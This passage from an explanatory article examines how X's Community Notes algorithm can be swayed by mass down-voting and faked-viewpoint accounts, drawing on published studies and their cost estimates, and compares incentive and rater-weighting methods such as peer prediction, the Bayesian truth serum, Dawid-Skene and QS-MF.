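Truong and colleagues then added "bad raters", who voted down notes they thought were good enough to publish. When these raters attacked every good note and made up about 12% of all raters, the system published none of the truly helpful notes, and everything it did publish was below standard. When they attacked only notes from one side of the viewpoint scale, about 20% of raters were enough to block all the good notes on that side, while notes on the other side were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to viewpoint,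 the share needed to block at least 90% of the targeted notes fell to as little as 5%.

The algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with its verdicts. This worked well against small numbers of bad raters, but larger numbers of them changed the verdicts themselves. If enough people vote down a good note, it gets a low score, and the people who voted it down then appear reliable.

The simulation scattered its bad raters at random across the notes, so it is better evidence about widespread bias than about an organised attack on one note. X had about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, and 5% to 20% of them would be roughly 58,000 to 230,000 people. But the average note had 92 ratings, and 20% of those is only about 18. A real group could send 18 people to the same note and have them vote honestly everywhere else, so the filter would be unlikely to remove them.

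The simulation may also make the algorithm look better than it is in some ways. The simulated raters had viewpoints that fit on a single scale, as the formula assumes, whereas real people disagree about many things at once.

### Notes that appear and then disappear

X keeps counting ratings after it publishes a note, so a note can later lose its helpful status and disappear from the post. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) covers notes written between November 2022 and the summer of 2024. Of the 43,782 notes that appeared on posts, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status. This happened more often on posts about health or politics and on posts by verified users and people with many followers.

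Publishing a note brings in new raters. The number of ratings rose by 17% for notes that kept their published status and by 90% for notes that later lost it. Most of the new ratings were positive, even for the notes that lost their status. But people whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more supportive, while people with opposing rating histories became more negative.

The opposing group cast only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after publication. When Chuai and colleagues removed that group's ratings and reran the algorithm, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. This fits the example of the nine raters and the one, where a few people with a rare position can move the line a long way.

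Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear mainly because of polarised or strategic voting rather than poor quality. Their evidence for the voting pattern is strong, but it doesn't show that the negative votes were unfair. Removing the votes of a note's opponents would raise the score of almost any disputed note, good or bad. Some notes probably also crossed 0.40 because their first few raters happened to like them, and fell back below it when more people voted. The data can't separate honest disagreement from partisan bias or an organised campaign.

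Some campaigns to vote down notes were public. De la Fuente and colleagues describe an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who called Hurricane Milton a "manufactured" weather event and then asked followers to vote down the note on the post. The note received a surge of "not helpful" ratings within an hour and then disappeared. Another influencer, Jackson Hinkle, made 24 such appeals in 2024, and half of the posts involved no longer have a visible note. That is higher than the 30.2% in Chuai and colleagues' data, but notes on political posts by well-known people disappear more often anyway.

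The Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) found a similar appeal by a channel with more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram. The note lost its helpful status after about a day. *Get Noted* found at least 20 more appeals by this channel and one other.

An influencer's followers are well placed to do this. Many of them probably share the post's viewpoint, so the algorithm will tend to place them on the opposite side from the note's likely supporters. They don't need fake accounts or any knowledge of the formula. De la Fuente and colleagues found no strong evidence of successful manipulation by foreign governments, which may mean that it's rare or well hidden.

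### Accounts that pretend to disagree

Promoting a bad note takes more effort, because raters on both sides have to support it. Selvam and colleagues studied whether one person could supply the support from both sides. They start from the fact that the algorithm has no information about raters except their ratings. An account that has agreed with one camp in the past is placed in that camp, whatever its owner believes. Someone with several accounts can therefore give them different rating histories, so that when they all support the same note, it looks like agreement between opponents.

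Baxter and colleagues argued that raters have a reason to give their real views, because their ratings decide which notes appear. This is true of someone who cares about all the notes they rate, but an attacker who cares about only one note loses little by misrepresenting their views on the others.

In a simulation with X's public data, 100 such accounts ended up at positions between −0.4 and 0.4, slightly short of the range the researchers wanted. The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings it would take to push recent notes over the threshold. The table shows the percentage of notes that needed fewer than ten. In the middle column, the extra ratings come only from positions that the simulated accounts reached, while in the last column they can come from anywhere in the range found among real raters.

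| Note's score before the attack | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

According to the paper, fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold. For accounts like those in the simulation, the figure is 7.0%. The lowest-scoring notes could not be pushed over, and the easiest targets already had scores close to 0.40. A low score also doesn't prove that a note is false. Some of these notes may have been accurate but lacked support from both sides, in which case a few fake supporters would have helped an accurate note get shown.

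Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of ten ratings at about $30. X requires each rater to have a verified phone number, which costs about $3 a month, and a vote takes about ten seconds, or five cents' worth of work at California's minimum wage:

10 accounts × $3 + 10 votes × $0.05 = $30.50

This is a rough minimum because it leaves out the work of giving each account a history. In the simulation, each account rated 100 other notes, which would add $50 for ten accounts at the same rate, unless software did the rating. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old. But an attacker could spread the cost by using the same accounts on several notes. Even at $80, the attack would be cheap for a company or a political campaign, though far more expensive than buying 20 upvotes on Reddit for 40 cents.

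The same method can also remove published notes, many of which would drop below the threshold after a handful of hostile ratings from well-placed accounts. X makes this slightly harder by letting some notes keep their status until they fall below 0.39 rather than 0.40.

### How a "not helpful" vote can raise a score

In rare cases, voting against a note increases its score. This happens because the algorithm fits a straight line to the ratings and uses the line's height at position zero as the score, even if nobody near zero has rated the note.

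Suppose all the raters so far are at −0.5 and have rated a note 1. Someone further out on the same side, at −1, now rates it 0. If we again ignore the penalties, the best-fitting line rises from 0 at −1 to 1 at −0.5, and so reaches 2 at position zero, which is higher than any real rating can be. One extremist's dislike makes the note seem more popular towards the centre, and the algorithm extends that trend to people who haven't voted.

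The penalties weaken the effect but don't always remove it. If all the raters are at −0.5 and vote "helpful", the note's score is 0.28, which is below the threshold. If one-tenth of the ratings are instead "not helpful" votes from raters at −1, the score rises to about 0.51, so the votes against the note push it over the threshold.

This can happen only if the existing raters are bunched together on one side and the new rater is further out in the same direction. Once some people on the other side have voted, their ratings keep that end of the line from rising. Selvam and colleagues call the effect "arguably an undesirable property". Because of it, a rater can sometimes help a note by misreporting their opinion, so the formula isn't strategyproof even for people with only one account.

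### X's defences

X adds other rules to the formula, one of which requires a published note to have at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, and sometimes more. This rule blocks the note in the last example, because all its supporters are on the same side. It does much less to stop accounts with faked viewpoints, because the attacker already has some on each side and would need to add a few more at most.

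Correlated-rater detection looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways. X can ignore these accounts' ratings, or recalculate scores without them to see which notes change a lot. The more often an attacker uses the same accounts together, the easier they are to spot. X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, which would catch accounts that someone uses heavily. Both methods are worse at catching a group that acts together only once. Correlated-rater detection could also affect honest people, because friends with similar interests and opinions may rate many of the same notes the same way.

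The newest defence limits attackers' ability to choose which notes they influence. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help". It now calculates a second score using only the ratings it asked for. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, X doesn't show the note. Contributors can still rate any note they like, and those ratings still count towards the ordinary score.

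As with showing a new Reddit post to a small random group, an attacker can't choose who gets asked. If X asks a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker who needs ten solicited ratings must have about 1,000 accounts, because on average only one in every 100 will be asked. The estimated cost rises about a hundredfold:

1,000 accounts × $3 + 10 votes × $0.05 = $3,000.50

With 1,000 accounts, the attacker would have only a slightly better than even chance of getting ten or more into the sample, and would need about 1,600 for a 95% chance. But each note has its own sample, so the attacker could reuse the accounts on other notes, and the cost per note would fall until X noticed them. The 1% is also only an example, and the protection depends on how many people X asks and how large a difference between the two scores it allows.

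Other defences would have clearer drawbacks for honest users. X could ask for stronger proof of identity, but some genuine contributors would stay away. It could raise the threshold or wait for more ratings, which would make manipulation harder, but notes are already slow and further delay would make them less useful. De la Fuente and colleagues found that half of the published notes in their data appeared more than 15.6 hours after the post. Bertani and colleagues cite an estimate that half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. Keeping the data secret would also hinder attackers, but it would prevent outsiders from doing studies like these.

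Four of the seven researchers who wrote *Gaming Consensus* work on Community Notes, and a fifth was an intern there. This probably helped them get the sampling check into the live system before they published the attack. It also gives them an interest in showing that the problem is under control. The hundredfold increase comes from their cost formula, and they didn't try the attack on the live site, where it would have affected real posts.

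The researchers' rating counts apply only to the core formula, without most of X's other defences. They also assumed that nobody except the attacker votes during the attack. Publishing a bad note would attract more raters, who might soon vote it down. The attacker would then have to keep adding votes or settle for a few hours of visibility, which might be enough during an election or a stock-market rumour. But an attack could need fewer ratings than the researchers calculated, because their step-by-step method doesn't always find the smallest number that would work.

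The sampling check also protects only against attempts to get a note shown. As Selvam and colleagues describe it, a large difference between the two scores can keep a note hidden but can't restore one. If a Telegram channel's subscribers vote down an accurate note, it stays hidden even if the contributors X asked thought it was helpful.

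## What happened when raters were judged by agreement with the outcome

Community Notes judges raters by comparing their ratings with the status it gives each note, because it has no answer key to check them against. In September 2022 Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a Rating Impact score of zero and could write notes only after raising it to five. According to the rules quoted by Social Media Today, the score rises when someone rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches the status it later gets, and falls when the rating is the opposite of that status. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) describes the score and the threshold of five as still in use.

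Suppose each match adds one point and each mismatch subtracts one. A contributor who matches nine verdicts in ten gains 0.8 points per verdict on average and needs about six verdicts to reach five points. Someone who matches six in ten gains only 0.2 and needs about 25. Someone who matches half of them makes no progress on average. Contributors can also lose the right to write notes if at least three of their last five end up "not helpful".

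A separate score determines whether someone's ratings count in the second round of scoring. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the formula as (s − 10h)/t, where s is the number of eligible ratings that matched the final status, h is the number of times the person rated a note helpful when other raters considered it extremely abusive, and t is the total number of eligible ratings. The threshold is 0.66, so a person with 100 eligible ratings and no such mistakes must match at least 66 verdicts. In the weighted loss, falling below the threshold would be like changing a rater's weight from 1 to 0. A rating is eligible only if it is made within a note's first 48 hours and before the note gets a status. Raters therefore have to predict the verdict and can't follow a visible score as Reddit users can.

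### Before and after October 2022

In *Auditing the Auditors*, Yeganeh Alimohammadi, Karissa Huang and two colleagues treat the introduction of Rating Impact as a natural experiment, comparing the periods before and after 1 October 2022. X's public data don't include raters' estimated viewpoints, so the researchers ran X's code on the ratings to produce their own estimates for each week from June 2022 to May 2023. They call the side of the viewpoint scale with more raters the majority and the other side the minority.

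| Measure | People and period | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | All raters, June 2022 to May 2023 | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Correlation between viewpoint alignment and rating | 1,202 people active both before and after, August to December 2022 | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Posts whose first note became "helpful", controversial topics | About 20 weeks on each side | 6.1% | 12.6% |
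| Posts whose first note became "helpful", other topics | About 20 weeks on each side | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Average squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | Three months on each side | 0.093 | 0.163 |

Viewpoint alignment is the rater's position multiplied by the note's, the term fᵤ × fₙ in the scoring formula. Before October it predicted ratings very well, because people liked notes from their own side and disliked notes from the other. Afterwards it predicted them much less well. Helpful notes became more common on all topics, but the increase was smaller on controversial ones. Between the 12 weeks before and the 12 weeks after, the gap between controversial and other topics widened by about 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1).

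Minority raters also turned to other subjects. Among 1,052 people active before the change, the share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points compared with everyone else's. Their total number of ratings didn't fall, so they hadn't just lost interest in rating.

This shift could have happened even if everyone rated honestly. Raters earn nothing from a note that never gets a status, and controversial notes are less likely to get one, so someone who wants five points quickly has a reason to choose notes about sport or films. The choice of notes could also explain part of the fall in the correlation. Two people who disagree about a note on Congress may well agree about one on a telescope, so their ratings will follow their politics less closely if they rate more notes on uncontroversial topics. To isolate the effect of conformity, researchers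 would need to compare ratings of equally divisive notes before and after the change.

### Other changes that autumn

The minority shrank even though people who joined between October and January were split almost evenly between the two sides, which by itself should have made it larger. The algorithm places raters relative to one another, so the viewpoint scale has no fixed centre. If many people join on one side, the centre can move towards them, and some existing raters can switch sides without changing any of their votes.

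Comparing earlier users with newcomers helps rule this out, because a shift of the whole scale should have affected both. Between October and January, earlier users moved 0.049 towards the majority on average, while newcomers hardly moved. The share of earlier users on the minority side fell from 31.4% to 24.8%. When the researchers used a 2025 version of X's code, the share fell only from 30.8% to 27.8%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how they estimate viewpoints.

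A bigger problem is that the new rule about writing notes didn't apply to most of those earlier users at first. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022) quotes an announcement from 21 December 2022 that extended the rule to people admitted before September. The correlation study ended on 1 January, so the rule applied to those people for less than two weeks of the study. Some may have adjusted earlier because they cared about their score or expected the rule to apply to them eventually.

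Newcomers had to earn five points before they could write anything, so they had the strongest reason to conform. If they conformed from their first rating, their positions wouldn't have shifted later. A cleaner test would compare people admitted just before the September change with people admitted just after it.

Raters may also have had a reason to agree with verdicts before Rating Impact existed. The page that describes the 0.66 threshold has special rules for notes from before May 2022, which suggests that this filter could be older than Rating Impact. If so, the study measured the effect of strengthening an existing incentive rather than creating one.

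The results for helpful notes have another possible explanation. Twitter relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, which is one reason helpful notes became more common on every topic. If notes on uncontroversial topics tended to fall just short of the old standard and notes on politics fell far short, the looser standard would have widened the gap even if nobody changed how they rated.

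Sorting topics into controversial and uncontroversial was also difficult. The researchers listed the rivalry between the footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo as controversial and climate as uncontroversial. Their main sorting program left out 64% of notes, and it agreed with each of two language-model methods on only about 11% of the notes that both had sorted. The gap widened whichever method they used, so sorting errors probably didn't cause it.

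The study is good evidence that rating behaviour changed, but weaker evidence that Rating Impact caused people to misreport their opinions, because other events may also have affected how they rated. Twitter announced Rating Impact together with plans to admit more contributors and show notes to more people. The company also changed hands that autumn, and Poynter (2022) reported on Elon Musk's enthusiasm for the programme shortly before the November midterm elections. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Praises Improved ‘Community Notes’ as Community Flags His Fake News* describes a further change to the algorithm, meant to identify more poor notes and restrict the people who often wrote them.

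Twitter said that the new rule had greatly improved the average quality of notes, but the announcement quoted by BGR contains no figures. If Twitter measured quality by the ratings that notes received, conformity among raters could have produced some of the improvement.

### A model of conformity

*Auditing the Auditors* also contains a model of how someone might rate under such a rule. The rater has a private view r of a note and expects the final outcome to be m. They choose the report a that maximises

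−(ρ/2)(a − r)² − ((1 − ρ)/2)(a − m)²

The first term is the cost of misreporting, and the second is the expected cost of disagreeing with the outcome. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the rater gives to honesty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best report:

a = ρr + (1 − ρ)m

Suppose a rater privately gives a note 0.9, expects an outcome of 0.3, and has a ρ of 0.6. The rater then reports 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. Community Notes offers only 0, 0.5 and 1, so the nearest available rating is "somewhat helpful" rather than "helpful". A second rater with the same ρ and expected outcome, but a private view of 0.4, reports 0.36. Their private views differ by 0.5, but their reports differ by only 0.3. The first rater moves more (0.24, against 0.04) because their private view was further from the expected outcome.

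The researchers assume that ρ is lower for controversial notes. They prove that if all raters report honestly, the estimated helpfulness of each note approaches its true value as the number of raters and notes grows. If raters conform, the estimate settles on the wrong value for at least one note. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the new ratings have the same distortion.

The damage this does depends on what outcome people expect. Suppose 80 raters from one camp privately give a note 0.1 and 20 from the other give it 0.9, and the camps are equally far from the centre of the viewpoint scale. Ignoring the penalties, the bridging score is the midpoint between the camps, 0.5. If everyone expects the plain average, 0.26, and has a ρ of 0.6, the camps report 0.164 and 0.644, and the midpoint falls to about 0.40. The larger camp regains some of the advantage bridging was meant to remove,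 because everyone's guess about the outcome reflects its size. If everyone had expected 0.5, the midpoint would have stayed at 0.5, and the only effect would have been to bring the camps' reports closer together.

The model doesn't easily explain why prediction errors rose. If σ² is the variance of the random noise in private views and σₘ² the variance of the noise in guesses about the outcome, the noise in the reports has a variance of

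ρ²σ² + (1 − ρ)²σₘ²

If ρ is 0.6 and raters' guesses are as noisy as their private views, the variance of the noise in their ratings is 52% of its level under honest reporting. Conformity should therefore make ratings easier to predict, unless the variance of the guesses is more than four times that of the private views. The programme's rapid growth seems a likelier cause of the larger errors, since it brought in many raters whose viewpoints the algorithm had to estimate from only a few ratings.

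The researchers propose weighting raters by how predictable they are given their viewpoint, but leave open whether this would change how people vote. Earlier researchers tried to influence behaviour directly, by paying people in a way that made honesty profitable.

### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced peer prediction, which pays a rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's report. This can reward honesty even when the honest answer is unpopular.

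Suppose raters consider 80% of a model's answers good and 20% bad. A rater who thinks an answer is good expects a 15% chance that a colleague will call it bad. A rater who thinks it's bad puts that chance at 40%, because the colleague may have noticed the same fault. If the employer pays for agreement, the second rater can still expect to earn more by reporting "good", which has a 60% chance of matching.

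Peer prediction instead treats a report of "bad" as a forecast that the colleague will say "bad" with a probability of 40%, and a report of "good" as a forecast of 15%. It pays for the forecast using a proper scoring rule, a formula that earns people the most on average when they state the probability they really believe. One such rule pays a dollar minus the squared error, which gives these average payments:

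| Rater's situation | Pay for reporting "good" | Pay for reporting "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the answer is good, colleague is honest | $0.87 | $0.81 |
| Thinks the answer is bad, colleague is honest | $0.70 | $0.76 |
| Colleague always reports "good" | $0.98 | $0.84 |

If the colleague is honest, a rater earns the most by reporting honestly, whichever opinion they hold. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to always report "good". Each rater then earns 98 cents without reading anything, compared with an average of 85 cents for honest work.

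*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) studies this problem for raters with two possible opinions, and proves that a slight change to the method can make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other. A second problem is that the employer has to know the probabilities in advance, such as the 15% and 40% in the example. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) gives both problems as reasons why organisations rarely use peer prediction, and mentions laboratory research in which people paid this way didn't always tell the truth.

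Later methods compare raters across several tasks. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) uses the example of hospitals labelling medical images. Each hospital's pay depends on the mutual information between its labels and another hospital's, which measures how much one set of labels reveals about the other. Two hospitals that label every image "benign" always agree, but their labels reveal nothing about each other, so on average they earn nothing.

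*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2018) uses other people's reports as an imperfect substitute for the truth and corrects for their errors, so that on average people get the scores they would have got if the right answers were known. The researchers tested this on data from human forecasters.

Raters could still coordinate on something that varies between tasks but has little to do with quality. If they all agreed to choose the longer of two answers, their choices would vary from pair to pair and still match each other perfectly. A method that uses only the choices can't easily distinguish this from excellent judgement.

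### The Bayesian truth serum

In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. They earn points for an accurate prediction, and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The organiser doesn't need to know any probabilities in advance.

The points for an answer are the logarithm of the ratio of its actual frequency to its average predicted frequency. If everyone predicts that 20% will choose B, but 30% do, people who chose B get ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41 points. People who chose A get ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The minority earns more for its answer than the majority, which can't happen if people earn points for matching the majority.

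Honest answers earn a higher expected reward because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. People who prefer B usually give a higher estimate of B's popularity than people who prefer A. Someone who prefers B should therefore expect the average prediction for B to be too low, which makes B the answer with the higher expected reward for them.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested this by asking people whether they recognised things like brand names and scientific terms, a third of which didn't exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented ones, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) also found more honest answers in large online surveys where the researchers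 knew roughly what honest answers should add up to.

These results don't show that the method would still work if raters coordinated. If everyone answers A and predicts that everyone will answer A, each person scores zero. When the points for answers and predictions have equal weight, honest raters' scores also add up to zero. Raters who agreed to answer A every time would therefore lose nothing as a group and save themselves the work. Strangers taking an online survey have little opportunity to arrange this, but people who spend months on the same labelling project might manage it.

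### Agreement rates and gold questions

Employers can check paid raters more simply. They can measure a rater's agreement rate, which is the share of the rater's choices that match those of colleagues who judged the same items. They can also hide gold questions, which are items they already have an answer for, among the ordinary ones.

An agreement rate creates much the same incentive as Rating Impact when it affects pay or future work and raters can guess what their colleagues will choose. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A on each of a set of pairs. An honest rater who prefers B will match a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time, while someone who clicks at random will match 50% of the time and so look more reliable. If the employer drops everyone below 60%, the rater who prefers B must vote against their own opinion on at least three-quarters of these pairs to keep the job.

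Easier items reduce the pressure. If the same honest rater matches colleagues 95% of the time on half the pairs, the rater averages 62.5% overall and passes. When raters can work out the right answer, such as whether a calculation is correct, doing so is usually also the best way to predict a colleague's answer. An agreement check then does little harm unless most people make the same mistake.

Gold questions avoid the pressure to conform when their answers come from something other than opinion, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. In the conformity model, a careful rater's private view then matches the expected outcome, so the rater reports honestly whatever the value of ρ. Raters can still cheat by sharing the answers or learning to recognise the gold questions.

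Gold questions are harder to use for matters of taste. If the employer takes the gold answer from an earlier majority vote, the question still checks agreement with other raters, just with a delay. If a staff member chooses the answer, raters have a reason to learn that person's taste and apply it to every item, since they can't tell which ones are gold. Suppose one item in 20 is a gold question and each wrong answer to one costs the rater a dollar. Raters can then expect to lose an average of five cents each time they depart from that person's taste, even though nobody checks 19 of the 20 items.

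The invented brand names suggest a way to catch careless raters without rewarding a particular taste. An employer could include pairs in which one answer is a copy of the other with the sentences scrambled. People with very different preferences should all choose the intact answer, though passing this test is weak evidence of how carefully they judge pairs that are closer in quality.

Sometimes an employer wants raters to conform. If a developer has written rules about which medical advice a model may give, gold questions can teach raters to apply those rules consistently. The resulting reward data measure how well answers follow the rules, so the developer would be wrong to treat the data as a survey of what people prefer.

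## Estimating from ratings alone how much each rater should count

An employer with no gold questions can still estimate how accurate each rater is, because accurate raters agree with one another more often than careless ones do. Suppose every item has a right answer, A or B, and raters make mistakes independently. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items (both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%). Two who are each right 60% of the time agree on only 52%. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a method that uses this pattern to estimate error rates in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true answer.

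### Estimating accuracy and answers together

The method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote on each item. It then counts how often each rater matches those guesses, separately for each possible right answer, because someone may be good at recognising A and bad at recognising B. Next it re-estimates the answers, giving accurate raters more influence, and uses the new answers to recalculate each rater's accuracy. It repeats these two steps, and each round fits the votes at least as well as the one before. The estimates eventually settle, though not always on the best solution.

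Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and A and B are equally likely beforehand. The first votes A and the others vote B. The odds in favour of A are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

so A has an 80% chance of being right, even though it lost the vote. This is the same as a weighted vote in which a rater with accuracy p has weight ln(p / (1 − p)). The first rater's weight is 2.2 and the others have 0.4 each. If we used accuracy itself as the weight, the majority would still win, by 1.2 to 0.9.

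*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared three ways of combining labels in a simulation with five expert and seven mediocre raters, three of whom labelled each item. Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7% of the right labels, while a majority vote and a simpler reliability-weighted vote each recovered 85.4%. The gap was wider when error rates depended on which label was right, at 88.1% against 79.4%, because only Dawid and Skene's method estimates a separate error rate for each right label. The simulated raters presumably made their mistakes independently, which suits that method.

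Huang and colleagues apply the method to reward data. Their raters can prefer either answer or call a tie, and a rater's reliability score is the average of the three accuracies. For each comparison they then measure how strongly the reliable raters agree. If a share p of the reliability-weighted votes goes to one answer, the agreement s and the comparison's weight in training are

s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

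weight = ½ (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as s / λ grows, and λ is a setting the developer chooses. If five equally reliable raters split 3 to 2, s is only 0.03. With λ = 1, that comparison gets a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous one gets 0.88. The weight can never fall below one half, so even an evenly split comparison counts at least half as much as a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues report that language models trained this way did better than models trained with standard methods.

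### When raters agree for partisan reasons

All of this assumes that agreement is a sign of accuracy. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes Dawid and Skene's approach as "a popularity contest for labels". If raters agree because they share a political side, the method will score the larger side as more accurate, even if it isn't.

Suppose 60 raters from one camp and 40 from another rate the same notes, and the two camps agree on one note in five. If we start by treating the majority vote as correct, the larger camp appears to be right every time and the smaller camp 20% of the time. Someone who is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 80% of the time, as long as we reverse their answers. The next round therefore counts a "helpful" vote from the smaller camp as evidence that a note is unhelpful. This leaves the majority's verdicts in place,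 so the estimates stop changing.

The same thing can happen in reward data. As with agreement rates, people with minority tastes will get low reliability scores however carefully they read. Huang and colleagues' method lowers the reliability scores of people who depart from the model's "true preference", even though they say this preference is a statistical summary and need not be the one correct answer.

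### Adding a sensitivity for each rater

Community Notes separates viewpoint from quality but lets every rater influence a note's score equally. Goyal and colleagues' method, quality-sensitive matrix factorization (QS-MF), gives more influence to raters whose votes follow note quality once viewpoint is accounted for.

The first step is to remove everything from a rating that has nothing to do with the note's quality. In the notation used earlier, the stripped rating is

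d = rating − μ − iᵤ − fᵤ × fₙ

Suppose someone rates a note 1. The global mean accounts for 0.17 of this rating, the rater's leniency for 0.17, and the viewpoint the rater shares with the note for 0.26. Subtracting these leaves a stripped rating, d, of 0.40. If viewpoints are held fixed and penalties are ignored, a note's ordinary Community Notes score is the plain average of its stripped ratings.

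The second step is to let raters respond to quality by different amounts. QS-MF multiplies the note's score by a sensitivity ρᵤ for each rater (unrelated to the ρ in the conformity model):

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + ρᵤ × iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Community Notes treats every rater as if ρᵤ = 1. When ρᵤ = 0, a rater's votes don't depend on quality.

The third step finds the score that best fits the stripped ratings, by minimising Σ (d − ρᵤ iₙ)². Setting the derivative with respect to iₙ to zero gives Σ ρᵤ(d − ρᵤ iₙ) = 0, and therefore

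iₙ = Σ ρᵤ d / Σ ρᵤ²

Each stripped rating now counts in proportion to its rater's sensitivity. Here is an example with three raters and no penalties.

| Rater | Sensitivity ρ | Stripped rating d | ρ × d | ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| Second | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.04 |
| Sum | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.29 |

The QS-MF score is 1.2 / 3.29, or about 0.36, while the plain average is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. The first two raters gave different ratings, but dividing each rating by the rater's sensitivity gives a quality of 0.4 in both cases. The third rater hardly responds to quality, so the −0.5 is probably noise and barely affects the QS-MF score.

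Goyal and colleagues also work out how much precision equal weighting loses. If the sensitivities are known and every rating is equally noisy, the variance of the best equally weighted estimate is larger by a factor of

(average of ρ²) / (average of ρ)²

In the example this factor is 1.097 / 0.81, or about 1.35, so a note would need about 35% more ratings from such people to make up for equal weighting. If everyone has the same sensitivity, the factor is 1 and no extra ratings are needed.

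In practice the sensitivities have to come from the ratings too. QS-MF estimates them by reversing the calculation and asking how closely a rater's stripped ratings follow the scores of the notes they rated:

ρᵤ = (Σ d × iₙ + λ) / (Σ iₙ² + λ), or 0 if this is negative

The sums run over the rater's notes. The penalty λ pulls the estimate towards 1, so a new rater starts with ordinary influence and loses it only after rating many notes in a way unrelated to the notes' quality. The algorithm holds the sensitivities fixed while it fits everything else, then updates them, and repeats this five times.

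Community Notes is circular in the same way as Dawid and Skene's method, since note scores determine the raters' weights and the weights determine the scores. Unlike in that method, a rater doesn't lose influence for disagreeing along the political divide. Someone who disagrees for another reason still can, including an expert who spots an error that everyone else has missed. Goyal and colleagues expect such an expert to regain influence once other raters learn about the error, but that may not happen.

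### How QS-MF did on Community Notes data

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on ratings of 365,431 notes by 412,381 raters from May to October 2024. They first checked whether sensitivity is a real trait by splitting each rater's ratings in half and estimating it separately from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but at only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings, who made up about 44% of those tested. The estimates are therefore reliable for the most active raters but much less so for most of the others.

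Sensitivity was almost unrelated to politics. Its correlation with a rater's distance from the political centre was −0.075, and average sensitivity was nearly the same on both sides.

The researchers then measured how many ratings each method needed to reach a given accuracy, using notes that eventually got at least 200 ratings. QS-MF needed 27% fewer ratings to match the ordinary algorithm's accuracy at 20 ratings, 26% fewer at 40, 30% fewer at 80 and 40% fewer at 160. Needing about 30 ratings instead of 40 would help a fact-checking system that often publishes its notes too late.

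These savings are much larger than the variance formula would suggest. The middle 80% of raters had sensitivities between 0.79 and 1.21, and for a spread that narrow the formula gives a loss of only about 3% or 4% from equal weighting. The penalty pulls the estimates together, so the real differences between raters are probably larger. But the test may also favour QS-MF. The researchers had no independent record of quality, so they compared each method's early scores with its own scores a few days later, and a method that quickly settled on the wrong score would do well.

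Another test used artificial ratings of notes whose quality was known. When 30% of the raters ignored quality, QS-MF reduced the squared error from 0.194 to 0.143. When none did, it reduced the error only from 0.107 to 0.101. This is better evidence that the method can recover quality, though the artificial raters followed the method's own formula and each one's sensitivity to quality was either 0 or 1.

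To simulate attacks, Goyal and colleagues formed 100 groups of real raters who each had at least 50 past ratings. Each group came from one side of the viewpoint scale, and all its members gave the lowest rating to the same set of well-rated notes from the other side. The set had as many notes as the group had raters. The table shows the average squared change in the attacked notes' scores, after putting all scores on a standard scale.

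| Raters and target notes per group | Movement with equal weights | Movement with QS-MF | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% |

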